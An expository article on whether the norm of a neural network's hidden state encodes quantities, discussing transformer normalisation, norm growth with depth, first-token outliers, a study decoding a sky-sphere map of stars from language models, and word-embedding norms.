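# Whether the norm of a neural network's internal representation encodes magnitudes

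## What the norm of an activation vector is, and what it would mean for it to encode a quantity

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. This list, called an activation vector, has a direction and a length. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes from its internal vectors, has mostly looked for meaning in directions. The norm might also encode a quantity, such as the distance of a star or the depth of a word in a sentence. Whether it does depends on which vector one measures and from which origin.

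Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token at each layer. That vector is the token's hidden state, h. It has d entries, where d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Every hidden state except zero factors in exactly one way:

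h = r u, with r = ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) and u = h / ‖h‖

Here r is the norm and u, a vector of length 1, is the direction. For example, the state (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the state (6, 8) has the same direction and twice the norm. For the norm to encode a quantity, r must at least change systematically with that quantity from input to input. This relationship also should not be merely the result of a confound, a third variable that affects both.

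### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

A transformer layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update that the Llama models and many others use as

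h_next = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

where F is the block and RMSNorm is a rescaling step, explained below. Applied over and over, the rule makes the state at any depth equal to the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. This running sum is the residual stream.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the architecture, points out that adding a vector v at one layer does not simply add v to the state at a later layer, because each block in between receives a changed input and writes something different. We can't deduce from the architecture how editing a hidden state will change the model's output, so we have to make the edit and measure the effect.

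What researchers usually expect to find in the stream goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. A feature, in their framework, is any function that gives each text a number, for example how positive its sentiment is. Linear representation says that the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors a_i, one per feature, each multiplied by the strength z_i of that feature in the text:

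h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility means that the inner product of h with another fixed vector b_i recovers z_i to within a small error. The vector b_i is a linear probe, the simplest kind of probe. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. Under this view, the direction a_i identifies the concept, and the extent of the state along a_i represents how strongly the concept is present.

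If only one feature were ever active, its strength and the norm would be the same thing up to a constant and a sign. With several active features they come apart, as the squared norm of the sum shows:

‖h‖² = Σ z_i² ‖a_i‖² + 2 Σ_(i<j) z_i z_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩

The first sum adds the squared strengths of all features in the text, relevant or not, and the second adds a cross term for each pair of features whose vectors are not perpendicular. If two features have vectors of length 1 and strengths 3 and 4, the norm is 5 when the vectors are perpendicular, 6.1 when their inner product is 0.5, and 3.6 when it is −0.5. Strengths of 5 and 0 also give a norm of 5, as do −5 and 0, because squaring removes the sign.

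Overlap also affects a probe, whose reading is the sum of z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ over all features j, but training can correct for it by choosing b_i perpendicular to the vectors of the other features. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap but the two probes still recover both strengths perfectly. They also prove that roughly k² log m neurons are enough to store m linearly readable features when at most k are active at once, so a layer can hold far more features than it has entries. The norm has no adjustable vector like b_i, so it combines the contributions of whichever features are active.

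A large constant component in the state makes the norm even less sensitive to a feature. Suppose every state contains the same component of length 20, and a feature perpendicular to it rises in strength from 0 to 5. The projection on the feature's direction also rises from 0 to 5, but the norm rises only from 20 to about 20.6.

### Four magnitudes, and the choice of origin

Papers use the word "magnitude" for at least four numbers. The table gives each one for the state h = (3, 4, 12), when the average of many states is (3, 0, 12).

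| What someone measures | How | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the whole vector | distance of h from zero | 13 |
| Norm after subtracting a mean | distance of h from the average state | 4 |
| Norm inside a subspace (here the first two coordinates, measured from zero) | length of the part of h that lies in the subspace | 5 |
| Projection on one direction (here the first axis) | signed length of h along that direction | 3 |

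The subspace in the third row is usually fitted to data, most often by principal component analysis. This means collecting many hidden states, subtracting their average, and finding the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few of these directions, called principal components, span the subspace. For instance, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reduces each state to 64 components before training a probe for the topic of a text. Because the method subtracts the average, a radius in the subspace is a distance from the average state, not from zero. The radius also need not track the quantity at all if the variable's values lie along a curve in the subspace, called a feature manifold.

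High variance does not make a direction important to later layers. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) predicted later hidden states from a few directions at an earlier layer, using either principal components or directions from a model of how the state changes across layers. Principal components were clearly better one layer ahead, with an advantage of 0.48 on a scale from the best possible predictor to a random one. Nine layers ahead, the advantage had shrunk to 0.12.

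The choice of origin can reverse the sign of a correlation with the norm. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0) have norms 1 and 2. Subtracting the centre (3, 0) moves them to (−2, 0) and (−1, 0), which have norms 2 and 1. A quantity that rises from the first point to the second therefore correlates positively with the norm before the subtraction and negatively after it. Both analyses are valid, so a reported correlation means little unless the reader knows which centre was used.

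Even for a single token, different measures of a state's size can move in opposite directions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracks a state's largest entry, the ratio of that entry to the median entry, and the root mean square of all entries, which is the norm divided by √d. During training, the ratio can keep rising while the largest entry shrinks, because the median shrinks proportionally faster.

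### What normalisation layers remove

Nearly all language models put a normalisation layer in front of each block. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula for the older version, LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β, with μ = (1/d) Σ h_k and σ = √((1/d) Σ (h_k − μ)² + ε)

The mean μ here is the average of the entries of one vector, which is a different thing from the average of many vectors in the table above. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift each entry (⊙ means entry by entry), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, the version in most recent models, leaves out the mean and the shift:

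RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

Substituting h = r u into this gives γ ⊙ √d · u, so the norm r cancels. LayerNorm has the same effect after subtracting μ. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* explains that it sends all vectors along one direction to a single point on a sphere. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise concludes that, with RMSNorm, the next computation receives only the direction. The final step, which turns the hidden state into scores for the next token, also comes after a normalisation layer, so it doesn't receive the norm directly either.

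Normalisation removes the scale of the whole vector, but strengthening one feature among many changes the vector's direction, which normalisation preserves. The norm within a subspace also reaches the next block, as a fraction of the total norm. For example, the first two coordinates of the state (3, 4, 12) have norm 5 out of 13, a share of 0.38. Doubling them gives (6, 8, 12) and raises the share to 0.64, and normalisation preserves that difference. Of the four magnitudes, a block behind a normalisation layer is therefore least likely to be able to read the norm of the whole vector.

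*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains probes to recover the links between words in a sentence's parse tree, once on raw hidden states and once on the same states after LayerNorm. The best scores were 0.7755 and 0.7741, respectively. Apart from a fixed linear map, LayerNorm changes the states only by dividing by σ, which varies from token to token. The small difference in scores therefore suggests that the norm, or overall scale, of a token's hidden state contributed almost nothing to these probes' performance.

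### How the norm still affects the output

A block computes its update from the normalised state, but the network adds that update to the raw state, so the norm affects the direction of the sum. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the same update barely moves a state with a large norm and substantially rotates a state with a small one. An update perpendicular to the state rotates it by arctan(update length / norm), so an update of length 5 turns a state of length 20 by 14.0 degrees and a state of length 40 by 7.1 degrees. Two states with the same direction but different norms therefore receive the same update from a block and leave it pointing in different directions, which gives the next block different normalised inputs.

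A standard shortcut estimates how much an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) directly contributes to the next-token scores while holding the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed. The exact calculation removes the head's contribution and recomputes the divisor, because removing a head changes the scale of the state and therefore the weight of everything else in the sum. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small the shortcut differed from the exact effect by 49 per cent of that effect's average size.

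They also trained the GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, replacing each state's own divisor with a constant. The loss of GPT-2 XL, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only about 0.03. They conclude that LayerNorm does little for language modelling itself. Without LayerNorm, a model could in principle use the norms of its states. But the retraining penalized differences in scale between token positions, which pushed the models towards states that differ less in norm. The result therefore doesn't show what a network would do with large differences in norm if it had access to them.

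### Growth with depth

Each block adds its output to the state, so the norm tends to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest version of the argument. If each of L layers contributes an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared norm is L and the norm is about √L. The norm can therefore grow through perpendicular updates alone, even if it doesn't represent any quantity. It grows faster when updates point in the same direction as the state. Figliolia and Millidge note that early in training, when block outputs resemble the original token vector, the norm can grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

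In trained models, the norm often grows faster than √L. Measurements on GPT2-XL in 2023 showed it growing by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, which compounds to nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41 of the model's 48. Dhor and Chen report per-layer factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports growth across five layers of 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in a Llama model. At each layer, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in the Llama model.

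These figures show no universal rate, and the architecture also matters. Models that normalise after the residual addition, as the earliest transformers did, keep the norm bounded. When researchers pool hidden states from several layers or compare raw norms between models, the differences they find will mostly reflect depth and architecture. A quantity that increases with depth would correlate with the norm for that reason alone.

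### The outlier first token

The first token of a text often has a much larger norm than the other tokens. Ruscio and colleagues measured this norm across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B. It was 1.13 at the start, 19.9 after the first layer, about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, and 248 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B it levelled off near 265. In both models, tokens in the middle of the text had norms about 14 times smaller at the same depth. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that this ratio peaks at 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 2, and at 11 in Gemma-3-12b.

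Sun and colleagues found that one or two early feed-forward blocks add enormous values to a few entries, producing a spike. These values stay in the residual sum through the middle of the network, until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In seven models, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the vocabulary produced such a spike when placed first. The spike depends on position much more than on the word, because in these models a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the first token has no earlier ones.

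The first token's norm cannot carry information about the text that follows. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this with eight prompts that began with the same automatic start marker, and found that the norm was identical in all eight. The spiking entries also keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so normalisation turns the states of different spiking tokens into almost the same vector.

Training conditions partly explain the size of these norms. Under RMSNorm, the gradient (the signal used to adjust the network) that reaches a token's state is inversely proportional to that state's root mean square. McClendon and colleagues suppressed large entries one at a time and found that the product of gradient and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected from the inverse relation. A large norm therefore weakens the gradient that reaches a token's state, whatever the token means.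 They also continued training from a point near the peak of the activations' size. The typical entry kept growing without weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, but shrank by 11 per cent with weight decay and a constant learning rate.

Leaving the first token in the data can change a conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares a measure of effective depth with a reference value. In Gemma-3-12b, the gap between them was −17 per cent with ordinary pooling of tokens and between +27 and +42 per cent under each of the controls. Rescaling all tokens to a common norm alone flipped the sign.

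### Decodable and used

A quantity is decodable from a vector if an observer can recover it from the vector, for example with a probe. Testing the norm in particular requires a norm-only probe, which receives only r, because a probe that receives the whole state may succeed through direction alone. The network uses a quantity if changing the part of the vector that carries it changes the output accordingly. Showing this requires an intervention, which is an edit to the hidden state while the network runs.

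A model may not use a quantity that an observer can decode from its activations, or may use one that the observer can't decode. Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B that best predicts a token's position in the text. Removing it reduced the influence of absolute position on the model's attention by only 3 per cent, so most of that influence did not depend on that direction.

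Outlier tokens are the opposite case, in which the network depends on a few huge entries of the hidden state but the norm they produce measures nothing about the text. That norm is the same for every text that starts with the same token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that held the three largest entries at zero or at a typical value throughout the network. Attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while tokens' attention to themselves and to their immediate predecessors hardly changed. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the norm, because forcing three entries down changes the direction of the state as well as its length.

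A clean test multiplies the whole state h by a constant c, leaving its direction u unchanged, but in a transformer this has a side effect. The next block returns the same update Δ, and the new state c h + Δ points the same way as h + Δ/c. Doubling the norm at one layer therefore has the same effect on direction as halving everything that later blocks add at that token. The output may well change, but perhaps only because later layers contribute relatively less. A change is evidence that the network uses the norm as a measure of distance, for example, only if the output moves as a larger distance would require.

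## Stars on a sphere: distance and brightness in the night-sky representation

If a language model's hidden states laid out the stars as they lie in space around Earth, the direction of a star's vector would give its position in the sky and the vector's length would give its distance from Earth. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for this layout in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They decoded a map of sky directions from six of the models, but the length of a star's vector on that map showed no clear relation to the star's distance. They measured this length in a fitted three-dimensional space, so the finding does not cover the norm of the whole hidden state.

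### Decoding positions in the sky

The data cover 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Crab Nebula and the Andromeda Galaxy. A constellation has no single position, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the centre of its area. They put each of the 188 names into 25 unfinished sentences about closeness in the sky, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". This gave 4,700 prompts, none of which mentions coordinates. They recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer and computed the principal components of these states.

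The target for each object is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Astronomers give positions in the sky as right ascension α and declination δ, the counterparts of longitude and latitude, which convert to

x = sin δ, y = cos δ sin α, z = cos δ cos α

Betelgeuse, at right ascension 89° and declination 7°, becomes (0.12, 0.99, 0.02). The squares of the three coordinates always sum to 1, so the target contains nothing about how far away the object is. A linear regression predicts the target from p, the object's values on the first eight principal components:

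ŷ = B p + b

Here B holds 24 weights and b holds three constants. To score the regression, Berdnikov and Liokumovich left out one object, fitted B and b on the other 187, predicted the missing object's position, and repeated this for every object. R², the share of the variance in true positions that the predictions explain, was 65 to 85 per cent in the six successful models. The median angular error was between 12 and 21 degrees, where a fist held at arm's length covers about 10 degrees and random guesses would have a median error of 90.

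In many of the models, the map lies mostly in the second to fourth principal components, while the first separates stars from constellations. The result depends heavily on the prompts. With generic prompts, such as "X was named after", R² from the first eight components dropped to almost zero, and only a weak signal remained in the first 32. The map may come from patterns in which names occur together in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives similar maps of months and years from such patterns. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how well this explains the map of the sky.

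The map was much harder to decode from gpt-oss-120b than from the other models. Wrapping the prompts in the special conversation format that OpenAI trained it on lowered the scores further. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for coordinates, with reasoning switched on, it placed over 70 per cent of the objects within 1 degree. The other models with a reasoning mode also placed most of the stars, galaxies, nebulae and clusters within 1 degree, far more accurately than the map would allow. These models therefore probably do not rely on the map when they state coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the hidden states, so nobody has shown that the models use the map.

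A probe can also create a map that the model does not have. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) raised this problem in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places on Earth, and reached an R² of 0.911 with the largest model. But a model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels.

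To test whether the model has a map of its own, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries. For each place, their error measure is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions would score 0.5. Holding out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model. The predictions placed held-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model does have its own map.

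The same worry applies to the sky, with constellations in place of countries. When the regression leaves out Betelgeuse, it still trains on Rigel, the Orion Nebula and Orion itself. So even if the model represented only which constellation each object belongs to, the regression could place Betelgeuse to within about the size of Orion. Berdnikov and Liokumovich put the typical radius of a constellation at 10 to 15 degrees, which is close to their best median errors. Leaving out whole regions of the sky would be a stricter test, but they don't report doing this.

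The small size of their regression is a better defence. It has only 27 adjustable numbers and takes eight components as input, so it cannot learn a separate direction for each of 88 constellations. Neighbouring constellations must already lie near one another in the hidden states. By comparison, the probes for the Earth had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate.

### A sphere or a flat map

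A good fit to a sphere does not by itself rule out a flat chart with right ascension on one axis and declination on the other, because the two layouts are partly alike. They differ most clearly at the edge of the chart, where right ascension jumps from 360° to 0°. Two stars on the celestial equator at 1° and 359° are only 2° apart in the sky, but a flat chart puts them at opposite edges. On the unit sphere, their squared straight-line distance is 0.0012, compared with 4 for two points on opposite sides.

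Berdnikov and Liokumovich used these distances to compare the layouts. They averaged each object's hidden states over the 25 prompts, kept the first eight principal components, and computed the squared distance between every pair of objects. Squared distances add up over perpendicular coordinates:

‖v_i − v_j‖² = Σ_k (v_ik − v_jk)²

If the hidden states contain a sphere, the matrix M of squared distances should therefore be a weighted sum of one matrix for each of its three coordinates. If they contain a flat chart, the matrices for right ascension (RA) and declination (Dec) should receive positive weights. They fitted both at once, after removing constellations that straddle the jump:

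M = β_x M_x + β_y M_y + β_z M_z + β_RA M_RA + β_Dec M_Dec + η

where η is the remaining error. The regression cannot divide the weight reliably between x and declination, because x = sin δ is almost a straight-line function of δ, so they merged those two terms. Right ascension is the coordinate that only the flat chart has. Its weight was zero or negative, while y and z, which only the sphere has, kept substantial weight. A real coordinate can only add to squared distances, so a negative weight gives no support to a right-ascension axis.

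This test covers only the first eight components, so a flat chart could exist in the lower ones. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose the first eight because directly fitting right ascension and declination gave mostly the same directions as the sphere.

The shape of the world does not determine which geometry a network uses to represent it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a synthetic task about cities, for which the researchers chose a flat map after first trying spherical coordinates. They argue that a nonlinear network forms its own internal layout, and that there is no fundamental reason for that layout to be a plane rather than a sphere. Researchers therefore have to compare how well each layout fits the network's hidden states.

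In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) had already made such a comparison for cities on Earth. Their prompts named three people and the city where each lived, then asked who lived closest to one of them. For each candidate shape, they fitted a linear projection that made distances between hidden states match distances on the shape, and measured the misfit on held-out points. The candidates were a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere with straight-line distances through it, and a globe with distances along its surface.

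The sphere with straight-line distances fitted best in all three models Berdnikov and Liokumovich tried. On a scale where higher is better, it scored 2.285 in Llama-3.2-3B, 2.135 in Qwen2.5-3B and 2.248 in gemma-2-2b. The sphere with surface distances came second in each, with 2.118, 1.975 and 2.073. The margins were small, and the models had only two to three billion parameters. The result for cities came earlier, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe their sky map as, to their knowledge, the first curved feature manifold with more than one dimension that does not split into one-dimensional parts.

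These models also answered the question about the cities correctly only 49 to 55 per cent of the time, when guessing between the two remaining people would give about 50 per cent. A spherical layout can thus be decodable even when a model fails at the task the layout would help with.

### The globe probe

An earlier probe for the globe used far more data. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict the x, y and z coordinates of landmarks instead of their latitude and longitude. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's landmarks, after removing about 7,000 for which the model could not name the right country, and kept a fifth of the rest for testing. The hidden states came from 70 per cent of the way through the model. The predicted positions were on average 535 miles from the true ones in a straight line, or about 0.14 Earth radii.

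On the sky sphere, an angular error of 12 degrees corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.21 radii, so the Earth probe seems more accurate. However, it was trained on about 26,000 landmarks and had access to all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, whereas the sky regression used 187 objects and eight components. The post also includes no test of the globe against the flat map. A probe with access to thousands of entries can compute either set of coordinates from finer features, such as a place's country or region, so predicting x, y and z successfully does not show that the model arranges places on a globe.

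The places in both studies of the Earth are all on its surface, at practically the same distance from the centre, so neither study can test whether the length of a representation encodes distance. Stars differ in their distance from the Earth, which makes this test possible.

### What the radial test measured

Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran the radial test separately for each model, at the layer with the lowest median angular error. They discarded objects whose mean squared angular error was more than twice the average, to keep badly placed objects from distorting the result. For each remaining object, the regression maps its eight components into the three-dimensional space that contains the unit sphere. The radius is the length of the resulting vector, ‖B p + b‖, measured from the centre of the fitted sphere.

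This fitted radius differs from both the norm of the hidden state and the norm inside the eight-component subspace. The matrix B stretches some directions, shrinks others, and maps at least five of the eight dimensions to zero. A hidden state could become much longer along those dimensions without changing the fitted radius.

A map with radius proportional to distance would be hard to recognise, because the distances to the 85 stars span about three orders of magnitude. If the farthest star were at radius 1, the nearest would be at about 0.001. A model that encoded distance would probably compress it, for example by taking logarithms. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the stars by radius with their order by distance, so it can detect any consistently rising or falling relation, however compressed.

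They plotted the correlations without printing their values. In words, the results were as follows.

| Variable | Objects tested | Relation to the fitted radius |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Earth | Stars | Weak and inconsistent across models; only Llama-3.3 barely passed p = 0.05 |
| Frequency of the name in text | Stars and constellations, separately | More frequent names slightly closer to the centre, mainly among constellations |
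| Apparent brightness | Stars | Brighter stars mostly farther out, but the relation was weak and had low significance |
| Type of object | All | Constellations farther out and stars closer in; the only robust relation |

The appendix gives the correlation for stars a positive sign. This contradicts the descriptions in both the appendix and the main text, which place stars closer to the centre, so the sign is probably a misprint.

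Object type is not a quantity like distance or brightness, and the reason for its effect is unclear. The word "constellation" may contribute. Berdnikov and Liokumovich removed it from the names before looking up how often the names occur, which suggests that the prompts included it. If so, the prompts for constellations and stars differed in wording as well as in object type.

A simple leak from the strong axis that separates stars from constellations is a less likely explanation, because shifting all constellations equally in one direction would push them outward on one side of the sky and inward on the other. Constellations cover the whole sky, so these changes would largely cancel.

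### How far the negative result reaches

Berdnikov and Liokumovich conclude that their map is not a hidden three-dimensional map of space, even one with a distorted but still clear dependence on distance. They do not calculate how strong a relation their test could have missed or how the fitting method affects the radius, so the calculations and objections below are not theirs.

The decoding scores already exclude a literal map of space. Suppose the hidden states gave every star's direction perfectly, but the radius varied with distance. The regression can change the overall scale of the map, but it cannot bring each star individually to radius 1. Its best possible R² is then about

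R² = 1 / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the radii divided by their mean. Distances that were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over three orders of magnitude would limit R² to about 0.29, far below the scores of the successful models. An R² of 0.85, on the other hand, permits a standard deviation of up to 42 per cent of the mean. A compressed encoding of distance could fit within that margin, so excluding it depends on the correlations.

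With 85 stars, a correlation must be at least about 0.21 in absolute value to reach significance at p = 0.05. Discarding badly placed stars raises this threshold, to about 0.23 if 70 remain. With all 85 stars, a true correlation of 0.21 would reach significance only about half the time, and one of about 0.3 would do so 80 per cent of the time. A true correlation of 0.5 would almost certainly have been detected in every model. The result is therefore strong evidence that distance is not a main determinant of the fitted radius, but it does not rule out a weak relation.

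The one significant result, from Llama-3.3, means little by itself. If there were no relation in any model and the seven tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. The tests are not fully independent, because they use the same stars and the models probably learned from much of the same text. The overlap would lower the chance somewhat, but not below 5 per cent.

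Inconsistency across models can be more informative than the separate p-values. If the true correlation were 0.2 in every model, each model's measured correlation would be positive about 97 per cent of the time. A change of sign between models would therefore be evidence against even a modest correlation shared by all of them. The models could still differ in how they encode distance, if they encode it at all.

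The choice of stars weakens the test of brightness in particular, because the sample covers a narrow range. Every star in it has an apparent magnitude of 2.5 or brighter. Lower magnitudes are brighter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. Sirius, the brightest star, has a magnitude of about −1.5, so the sample spans a factor of about 40. The naked eye can see stars down to about magnitude 6, which is a range of about 1,000. The sample is also concentrated at its faint end, with about 60 of the 85 stars between magnitudes 1.5 and 2.5.

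A narrow range makes a correlation smaller even when the underlying relation stays the same. For example, assuming a linear relation with constant scatter, a correlation of 0.4 among all visible stars would fall to about 0.21 in a sample with half the spread in magnitude, which is right at the threshold for statistical significance with 85 stars. So the weak result for brightness is compatible with a moderate relation over the full range.

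Distance still varies by a factor of about 1,000, so it does not have the same problem. But a distant star can enter this sample only if it emits a great deal of light. Light output is proportional to apparent brightness times distance squared, so ranking these stars by distance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by light output. Even a strong correlation with distance would not have shown whether the radius tracked distance or light output.

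Distance is of little use for the proximity prompts, which are about what appears next to an object in the sky. Two stars can appear side by side even if one is a hundred times farther away than the other. The sky map nearly disappeared from the leading components when the prompts changed, so a code for distance might appear only when the text is about distance. Neither the proximity prompts nor the generic ones are about how far away an object is. The generic list includes prompts about magnitude and luminosity, but the radial test used the proximity prompts.

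Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose the layer and subspace for how well they give directions, so a separate code for distance could appear at another layer or outside the first eight components. A probe trained to predict the logarithm of a star's distance from the whole hidden state would test whether distance is decodable at all. Showing that the norm encodes distance would also require a probe that uses only the norm.

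### Why poorly decoded objects move inward

The regression itself can also change the radius. Its targets are points at distance 1 from the centre, and it minimises squared error, so when a hidden state leaves the position uncertain, the best prediction is an average of the possible positions, which lies inside the sphere.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be at either of two positions separated by an angle θ. Predicting the midpoint between them minimizes the expected squared error. The midpoint lies at radius cos(θ/2), which is 0.94 when the positions are 40 degrees apart and 0.5 when they are 120 degrees apart. So the fitted radius shrinks as the position becomes less certain, even if the norm of the hidden state stays the same.

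The same effect appears in the sample as a whole. In a least-squares fit with a constant term, the variance of the predictions equals R² times the variance of the targets. If the objects cover the sky evenly and the fit has an R² of 0.75 on its training data, the root-mean-square radius of the predicted positions is about √0.75, or 0.87.

Anything that helps a model learn an object's position could therefore increase the fitted radius. Bright stars are famous, and text about them probably gives their positions more often, which could explain why they tend to lie slightly farther out. Constellations would also lie farther out if the regression placed them more accurately than stars. Berdnikov and Liokumovich mention that the successful models did no worse on constellations but do not publish that comparison.

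Shrinkage explains the frequency result less well. Objects with common names should lie farther out because they are easier to place, but they lie slightly closer to the centre. Name frequency may be a poor measure of how much a model has read about an object, since Cancer and Phoenix are common words for reasons unrelated to astronomy. Still, shrinkage is unlikely to explain all the radial results.

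Discarding the worst-placed objects removes the most extreme shrinkage, but the remaining objects still shrink by different amounts. One check would be to correlate the fitted radius with each object's angular error, then test distance and brightness while holding that error fixed. Another would be to measure length without the stretching by B, directly in the three dimensions of the hidden state that contain the map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich report neither check.

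### Reading angles and radii

The angles on a well-fitted sphere do not depend on these questions about length. Dividing the inner product of two fitted vectors by both radii gives the cosine of the angle between them. For example, vectors with radii 0.9 and 0.7 and an inner product of 0.315 have a cosine of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives the general result that on a unit sphere this angle equals the shortest distance along the surface. For the sky map, the angle estimates how far apart two objects appear from Earth, subject to errors in the fit. The angle between two raw hidden states cannot replace this estimate, because it also depends on everything else those states contain.

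Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered geographic structure from the direction alone of text embeddings, the vectors that some models output to represent a whole text. They built an axis from pairs of contrasting examples and ranked places by the cosine between each embedding and that axis. Multiplying an embedding by any positive number leaves this cosine unchanged, so the norm could not have contributed to the ranking.

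Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to read separation from angles. They start from the linear representation hypothesis but let each feature's vector v_f change with the feature's value, such as a particular colour or date:

h = Σ_f ρ_f v_f, with ‖v_f‖ = 1 and ρ_f > 0

If nearby values always have similar directions, and this similarity depends only on how close the values are, then the length of a path through the unit vectors is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the values. A small angle between two vectors therefore gives the distance between their values, up to a constant factor, and longer distances come from adding up small steps. In the experiments on years, months and weekdays, the vectors were rescaled to length 1 before their shape was studied, which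 removed any information in their original lengths.

In this framework, ρ_f, the length of a feature's contribution, represents how strongly the feature is present. For the night sky, a larger radius would mean that the prompt evokes an object's position more strongly, not necessarily that the object is farther away or brighter. This could also explain why constellations have a larger radius, since text about constellations is mostly about where things are in the sky. An observer can therefore read angles on a sphere in the hidden states as separation, but any meaning for the radius needs a separate test.

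## Word and image embeddings: frequency, informativeness and picture quality

Norms track an external property most clearly in embeddings, the vectors that networks assign to whole words or images. A word embedding with a larger norm usually belongs to a word with more distinctive contexts, although the word's frequency also affects the norm. The norm of an image embedding can indicate how familiar or recognisable the picture is. These are properties of the training data or the picture, not physical quantities such as the size or distance of the thing named or shown.

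### Words with distinctive contexts

Word2vec, a small network from 2013, learns one fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary by predicting which words occur close together. Most applications compare only the directions of these vectors. On a word2vec forum, some users thought a vector's norm reflected only the word's frequency, while others thought it also reflected how similar the word's contexts were to one another.

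Schakel and Wilson (2015) examined both ideas in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, using the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Month names were a convenient case because in these abstracts they nearly always give the date of a school or conference, except for "may", which is usually a verb.

| Word | Occurrences | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
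| march | 37 | 4.90 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

The norm generally rose with frequency among the names of the months, except for "May", which is far more frequent than the other eleven but has the shortest vector. Schakel and Wilson explain this by averaging, since each context moves a word's vector in some direction during training, and movements in different directions partly cancel.

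Across the whole vocabulary, norms rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Among words of similar frequency, those from topics peripheral to the collection often had the longest vectors. For example, "inflation" occurs 571 times and has a norm of 4.64. But frequent words also tend to appear in more varied contexts, so the effects of frequency and context variety cannot be cleanly separated using ordinary text.

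### Controlled changes to the training text

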